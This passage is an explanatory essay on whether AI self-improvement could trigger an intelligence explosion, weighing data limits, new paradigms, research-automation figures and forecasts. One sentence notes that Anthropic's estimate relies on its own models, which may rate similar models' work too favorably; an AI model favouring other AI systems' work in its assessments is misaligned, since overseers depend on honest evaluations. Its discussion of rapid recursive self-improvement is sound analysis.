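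The two models therefore give opposite answers about whether a software explosion is possible, and the data can't show which is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially undermines the second model, because it forces the number of large experiments to be constant.

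The dispute is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms will reduce the compute each experiment needs, so AI could run more experiments on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this doesn't help, because better algorithms improve the largest models just as much and the gap between an experiment and those models stays the same. A company could test this by checking how often small runs correctly predict which changes will help its largest model.

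People could also be the bottleneck, if some research tasks remain beyond AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two benefits of better software. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Running more copies of an AI doesn't help with tasks it can't do, so if self-improvement raised only efficiency, the speed of human work would eventually limit progress. The model leaves out limits on training and experimental compute.

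### Data

Models also learn from data, and companies can't copy data about new subjects as easily as they copy software. Davidson agrees that this would slow an explosion but doubts that it would stop one. He considers the quantity of data the least serious problem, because software progress partly consists of learning more from the same data and researchers can reuse a dataset in every experiment.

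Improving the quality of the data is harder. Companies now do this by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate their work, and both methods rely on skills people already have. Once AI is better at research than any person, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about each problem for much longer. Davidson expects this to be possible but more expensive.

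He also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist at first, and a few AI-written papers would not be enough because current models need many varied examples to learn a new concept. AI might match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on methods it invents, until it has generated enough training material or can learn from fewer examples.

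Davidson's main argument is that these costs apply equally to every step. If each doubling takes 50% longer, ten doublings at $r = 1.2$ take 28 months instead of 19. Each doubling still takes 89% as long as the one before, so progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

The argument fails if the delays from data problems grow. At $r = 1.2$, the acceleration disappears if these problems lengthen each doubling by 12% more than the one before, and at $r = 1.9$, the threshold is 39%. The delays might well grow if every advance moved AI further from the subjects people have written about, or made its work harder to check. They would shrink if AI learned to master new ideas from a few examples, as people do. Davidson cites one piece of evidence that the delays are small. In some areas, companies already train on data close to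 the best that experts can produce, and progress there may not have slowed.

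## Whether AI could find the next paradigm itself

A self-improvement loop that has exhausted the gains from its current method can continue only if people or AI systems find a new one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats new paradigms and recursive improvement as separate routes to superintelligence, though both could happen at once. If AI systems could find the new paradigm themselves, the limits of the present one would matter much less.

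### The argument for a stall

In 2023 the software engineer Steve Newman argued that language models would improve quickly for a while and then level off well short of superhuman ability. He expected fast progress to resume only when researchers gave models a working memory and a way to explore a problem through repeated attempts, which might mean moving away from language models. Newman also thinks that a large team of superhuman AI researchers would have ideas as important as deep learning. But if today's method can't produce such researchers, AI capable of finding the next paradigm would arrive only after people had found it themselves.

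Developers have since added part of both missing abilities without replacing the Transformer. Reasoning models try several approaches before they answer, and agents save notes and test results in files that they read later. OpenAI's record resembles Newman's forecast, since its pretraining almost stalled after GPT-4 and most of its later progress came from reasoning. But the first reasoning model appeared only 18 months after GPT-4, and it used the existing architecture. Newman may have correctly identified what was missing but overestimated how hard it would be to add.

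Memory is the less complete of the two. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so it can write down what it learns but doesn't become more skilled. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, explains why developers can't simply keep training it. New training overwrites what the weights already hold, and the loss is sudden, whereas people forget gradually. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models.

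Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the problem is more basic. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (IT之家, 2026) reports that he repeated in late November that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. He has often supported this with a rough calculation that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to around $10^{14}$ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large model.

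The calculation is weak evidence, because most visual data repeats what the eye saw a moment before. People born blind receive far less of it and reason just as well. Leading models also learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning, not only from human text. LeCun's comparison with driving is better evidence, because a teenager learns to drive in hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

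Even if LeCun is right about the physical world, language models might still find their own replacement. He grants that they do very well at programming and mathematics, as IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports from a talk in Seoul. Designing a new learning algorithm consists largely of programming and mathematics, and doesn't require physical skills such as driving. But it may also require a kind of judgment that models lack.

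Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, makes a related criticism. In a November 2025 interview summarized in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expected more scaling to bring further gains but not another leap like those of the previous decade, because models generalize much worse than people do. He concluded that the field would have to return to research.

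By July 2026 Sutskever had told Bloomberg that his company had "research that is worthy of scaling up", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), and a deal with Nvidia would give the company about ten times as much computing power. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) relays talk of a model that updates its weights as it reads, which would address the memory problem. That account rests on an investor's remarks and on rumor, so it is weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem. If it is true, people found this new method before AI could.

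### Insights that have to come in order

A large company could run millions of AI researchers at once, but numbers may not help if each insight depends on the one before. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a model of this for people who work with AI agents. A task consists of $E$ decisions, and a fraction $\nu$ of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't work out from its existing knowledge what the right choice would be. People have to make those decisions and also spend some effort $c$ per decision on checking, correcting and dividing up the work. Their total effort is

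$$H = (\nu + c)\,E.$$

Better agents reduce $\nu$ and $c$, but a task twice as large still takes people twice as long. The novel decisions cap the overall speed-up at $1/\nu$, however many agents a company runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years, which Liang considers compatible with the model. A speed-up of 10 to 20 times requires a novel share $\nu$ of no more than 5–10%.

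The model's assumptions contain most of its conclusion, as Liang partly acknowledges. It defines novel decisions as those the agent can't handle and assigns them to people, so it can't be used to predict whether AI will learn to handle them. It also excludes AI that pursues its own research goals and assumes that an agent learns nothing during a task. If learning instead reduced the chance that the $t$th decision is novel to $1/t$, people would make only about nine of a task's 5,000 decisions, compared with 500 at a constant 10%. Liang says the model is most likely to fail if agents can learn this way, which Newman thinks language models can't do.

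The claim about parallel work survives in a weaker form. Suppose that a new paradigm needs $n$ insights in order, and that finding each one takes a single team $s$ years on average. Testing and absorbing it takes another $\tau$ years, which no amount of staff can shorten. If $k$ teams search independently and success comes at random, the expected total is

$$T = n\left(\tau + \frac{s}{k}\right).$$

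Suppose five insights must be found one after another, and each takes one team two years to find and three months to test. One team would need about 11 years, while a hundred teams sharing the search would need 16 months. Adding thousands more teams would save hardly any more time. If each insight instead took three months to find and two years to test, a hundred teams would still need ten years. Parallel work can therefore greatly shorten a chain of insights when most of the time goes into the search, but it helps very little when most of the time goes into experiments that must be run in sequence.

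AI that thinks faster could also shorten the testing, except for the wait for training runs. The Transformer's history suggests that both kinds of delay matter. Its ingredients arrived over several years, each building on published results, while many groups tried ideas that led nowhere.

### How long the wait might be

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander starts from the skeptics' premise that AI needs a new paradigm and asks how large a change they have in mind. The brain is a neural network, so human-level AI can probably be one too, and LeCun expects human-level AI to stay within deep learning. In that case, the missing advance may be about as large as the Transformer, and by Lindy's law it has a 25% chance of arriving within three years.

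The number comes from a simple argument. Suppose that the present falls at a random point in the wait between two advances, and that $a$ years of the wait have passed. The wait lasts more than $x$ further years only if the part already over is less than $a/(a+x)$ of the whole, which has a probability of $a/(a+x)$. The chance of an advance within $x$ years is therefore

$$P = \frac{x}{x+a}.$$

With $a = 9$, the chance of a new paradigm is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. Someone who uses the rule to expect a new paradigm soon also has to accept these chances of a long wait.

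The three-year figure also changes with assumptions that the history doesn't settle.

| Assumption | Chance within three years |
|---|---|
| Alexander's rule, counted from the Transformer | 25% |
| Alexander's rule, for an advance as large as deep learning | 16% |
| Constant rate, with three Transformer-sized advances in about 70 years | 12% |
| Alexander's rule, if only half of such advances supply what is missing | 14% |
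| Alexander's rule, if research now runs at twice its earlier pace | 40% |

The third row counts the multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and the Transformer. The fourth row matters because the next advance as large as these might fix a different problem. In the last row, three years of research produce as much progress as six years did before. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before makes this plausible. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and the search for new paradigms may not have sped up as much.

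Alexander regards his figure as conservative because the number of researchers working on AI is growing quickly. In most fields, he argues, new ideas get harder to find while the number of people looking for them rises, and the two effects roughly cancel. Moore's law, for example, kept its pace while the number of researchers grew to 18 times its earlier level. AI has added researchers faster than other fields and will soon add AI systems as researchers too, so Alexander expects advances to come faster than the rule predicts. This assumes that new ideas keep getting harder to find at an ordinary rate, but the difficulty could jump if the remaining problem is of a different kind.

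Alexander also expects little delay between discovering a new method and using it fully. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centers now exist. If scaling stopped working, he thinks laboratories would try the many proposals they already have and find one that worked within a few months. The solver CPLEX is an encouraging precedent, because its largest improvement came from thirty years of published ideas that commercial developers had hardly used. The best objection is the 43-year gap in his own list of landmarks between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. Researchers had plenty of proposals during those decades but mostly lacked computing power. Computing power is no longer as scarce, but if the field stalled tomorrow, it might lack something else that nobody has yet identified.

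### A sudden leap after the switch

Byrnes also expects a new paradigm, but thinks the switch would be far more abrupt. He describes two views of machine learning in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. On the first, once people try to do a particular thing, they quickly get close to the best efficiency possible with their data and hardware. On the second, thousands of person-years of small discoveries add up to improvements of several orders of magnitude. Byrnes favors the first view, which fits his estimate that core algorithms have improved less than tenfold since the Transformer.

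Byrnes thinks the first view makes the next paradigm more dangerous, though it may sound reassuring that refinement soon runs out. If a new method needed years of refinement before it became powerful, people would have warning and other developers could catch up. But if a few months of work take it close to its ceiling, and that ceiling is far above human ability, there may be almost no time between the first working version and superintelligence.

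His case is stronger if, as he expects, the future method doesn't depend on training data for its abilities, because developers then won't have to spend years collecting and improving data. He also expects it to need very little computing power to go from an untrained network to human-level AI, so researchers could test changes quickly. With the computing power for one run of $10^{26}$ operations, a laboratory could make a thousand attempts of $10^{23}$ operations each.

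The argument depends mostly on those two expectations, and the history of language models can't support them, because language models need enormous amounts of both data and computing power. Byrnes says that the analogy isn't strong evidence and that other cases, such as image recognition, might point the other way. Chess does point the other way, since most of the neural network's lead over Stockfish's old evaluation came after the switch.

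Genome sequencing comes closer to what Byrnes expects, since progress slowed after the new machines' first four years. But four years is much longer than the months in his scenario, and companies had worked on the machines before they appeared in the cost data. No technology with a long record in the earlier sections went from a first working version to near its ceiling in a few months. A method that runs entirely in software and needs few resources might be the first, so a sudden leap looks unlikely from the record but remains possible.

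### Methods that can be extended

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues more abstractly that the step from human-level AI to something smarter depends on how people built the human-level system. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and the improved method produces more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produced the AI, people or the AI itself can extend the method to produce a smarter AI. If that AI is also better at extending the method, the process can repeat.

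Some methods of creating intelligence don't keep producing smarter minds as the methods improve. Biological reproduction has produced billions of human minds, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Copying a human brain in software would have the same limitation, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no smarter than the original. Distillation already has this limitation, since a student model that imitates its teacher more faithfully doesn't surpass it.

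By this standard, pretraining on human text is only partly extendible. More computing power and better data keep improving the models, but they are still trained to predict what people wrote. Reinforcement learning extends further because it doesn't depend on human examples, but it works best where a program can check the answer. Only some AI research can be checked this way, so reinforcement learning could keep making models better at programming while doing less to improve how well they choose research questions.

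An AI could satisfy Chalmers's condition without extending the method that built it. Chalmers makes this point about brain copies, which could run in large numbers on faster hardware and might invent an extendible method much sooner than people would. Likewise, a language model near the limit of its own method could help design a different one. A self-improvement loop therefore doesn't have to stop when its first method reaches its limit, unless the AI is still too weak to find another.

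*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) offers a way to measure whether a method is being extended in this sense. A loop counts as recursive self-improvement if each system helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and if this continues from one system to the next. Faster progress alone isn't enough, because a laboratory limited by human effort could speed up by using ten times as much computation on each improvement. It would then have more systems, but they wouldn't be getting better at improving themselves.

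Nobody has shown that a self-improvement loop exists at scale. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the experiments and finds systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. None of the experiments shows self-improvement that reliably accelerates. Wen lists the quality of feedback and the lack of independent validation among the main obstacles.

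### What AI does in research today

The companies' own figures show AI taking over research work quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

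These tasks are parts of research that someone has already planned. Monitoring a run means noticing when something has gone wrong, and serving code makes an existing model run better. Neither involves proposing a different kind of model. Developers can test serving code directly, so the gap between the two rates also suggests that a task can be fairly easy to check and still hard to do.

Anthropic has come closer to measuring who directs the work. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may rate similar models' work too favorably. If the share measured time and Claude's part took no time, research would still run only about 1.35 times as fast unless AI also sped up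 the remaining 74%. That limit would soon rise if Claude's share kept growing at the rate it did between February and August.

People still set the direction of research. In an interview with Der Spiegel (2026) shortly before he joined OpenAI, a researcher, Yang, said that no current model could break the single instruction to develop a superintelligence into smaller tasks. People decide which part of the code AI should improve, and they have to review the results because AI is not yet good enough at judging its own work. The field has moved quickly since the interview in June, and OpenAI's success rate on research tasks was still rising in October.

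AI has gone further in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where it now overturns beliefs that experts held for decades. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of $n$ numbers contains three that add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points. The obvious methods take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps, and researchers widely assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent. They used this assumption to argue that many other problems couldn't be solved much faster either.

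*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted both assumptions in October 2026. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

The gain in speed is negligible. For a list of a billion numbers, $n^{0.0008}$ is about 1.017, so the number of steps falls by less than 2% even if the new algorithm has no extra overhead. The list would need about $10^{376}$ numbers for the number of steps to halve. But the algorithm removes a limit that most experts believed in, so by the test in the first section, it has a better claim to be a new paradigm than many changes that made real programs much faster.

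Other results lie between the two. Genewein and colleagues list AI systems that found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved circuits in production chips. Those systems varied programs and kept the ones that scored better, which is refinement. The list also includes a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. People had posed the conjecture but failed to settle it.

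Such results can take enormous effort. Sunehag describes how OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents for 88 hours to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with a smooth outside force, can break down in finite time. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Days earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that solving such problems matters mainly for the understanding people gain along the way. He thought a solution found out of public view with huge computing resources would add almost nothing to mathematics.

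For self-improvement, it matters whether the result makes later results easier to find. The first signs were good. A paper posted the next day used a language model to study the computer-checked proof and derive a further theorem from it, and another study explained part of the construction more simply. Sunehag distinguishes such reusable understanding, or "grasp", from success through sheer work, or "grind". A new paradigm found by grind could still restart progress in AI, because a training method works whether or not anyone understands how it was found, but it would do less than one found by grasp to help AI find the paradigm after that.

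### Why cheap checking favors refinement

All these mathematical results answer questions that people had already posed precisely, and a proof can be checked without repeating the search that found it. Such checks make an unreliable agent far more useful. An agent that succeeds at 46% of its tasks has about one chance in 2,400 of completing ten in a row. If a quick test reveals every failure, and each new attempt has the same chance of success, the agent needs about 22 attempts on average to complete all ten. Real failures are less random, since the agent will fail some tasks every time, but the difference is still very large.

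Refinements to a training method are nearly as easy to check. An agent changes one component, trains a small model and compares the loss with the previous best. A new paradigm is harder to test this way because its first version may perform worse than a method that thousands of people have tuned for years, and its advantage may appear only in larger, more expensive runs. It may also be designed for a different goal. For example, LeCun's world models predict the consequences of actions, so comparing how well they predict text would be meaningless.

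A system that keeps only changes that raise its score will therefore tend to discard new paradigms early, while they still score worse than existing methods, much as selection in Lenski's flasks worked against the first step toward using citrate. People sometimes fund low-scoring ideas anyway, and an AI system could do the same, but a person or system has to judge which of thousands deserve funding. That judgment is hard to train because it may take years to learn whether it was right.

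The problem is smaller for new architectures that keep the same training goal. Gundlach and colleagues found that extra compute helps Transformers more than LSTMs even in very small models. An agent that looked for steeper scaling curves instead of lower losses could have recognized the Transformer's promise from experiments that are now cheap to run. Such curves can mislead when researchers extend them too far, but they are good enough to choose candidates for larger tests. So AI could probably find a successor to the Transformer with the same training goal by using methods close to those it already uses. A change in what models learn from, or in what they are trained to do, would be much harder to find this way.

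The main disagreement is therefore about how large a change the next paradigm requires. If it requires only a tweak to the architecture, many agents running experiments that use little compute may be able to find it. If Sutskever is right that models generalize badly for reasons nobody understands, agents would first need a good test of generalization, and models trained against any fixed test tend to get better at that test without generalizing better. Human researchers face the same difficulty but have still found new paradigms, after long searches with many dead ends. AI that only helps them search faster would still help them find the next one sooner.

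### Current forecasts

Forecasters who have seen all this evidence still disagree by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published new estimates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

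Their main reason is an estimate that AI already speeds up research at one laboratory. That is mostly evidence about refining existing methods, so the forecast depends on refinement being enough or on AI finding whatever else is needed. The best human researchers sometimes invent new methods, so an AI that could fully replace them would have to do so too.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Even on this more cautious forecast, there is about a one-in-five chance that within about two years AI will either have found the next paradigm or have surpassed human experts without it.
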